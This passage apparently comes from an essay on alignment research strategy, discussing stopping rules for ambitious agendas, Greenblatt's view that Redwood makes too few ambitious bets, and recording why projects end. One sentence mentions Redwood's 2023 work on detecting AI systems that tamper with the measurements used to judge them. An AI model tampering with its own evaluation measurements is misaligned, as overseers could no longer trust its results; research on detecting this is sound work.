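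The outcomes of the most ambitious agendas may come too late for anyone to learn from them. *Have we already lost*, a post from April 2026, lists several agendas that try to solve large parts of the alignment problem and judges that none has yet had massive success, though work on all of them continues. Their supporters can reply that it's too early to say, and they could be right.

Strict stopping rules would also favour modest projects, which produce early results more reliably. Greenblatt worries that Redwood has overcorrected since its interpretability work and now makes too few ambitious bets, and he thinks the whole field has the same fault. A group could set aside a fixed share of its time for long projects and ask at each check whether the team has learned something that changes its plans, rather than whether it has succeeded.

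Recording why a project stopped also helps. In 2023, Redwood worked on detecting AI systems that tamper with the measurements used to judge them. The work was slow partly because the models of the time were too weak for the experiments. A group that stops a project for such a reason can write down what a model would need to be able to do to make the idea worth trying again.
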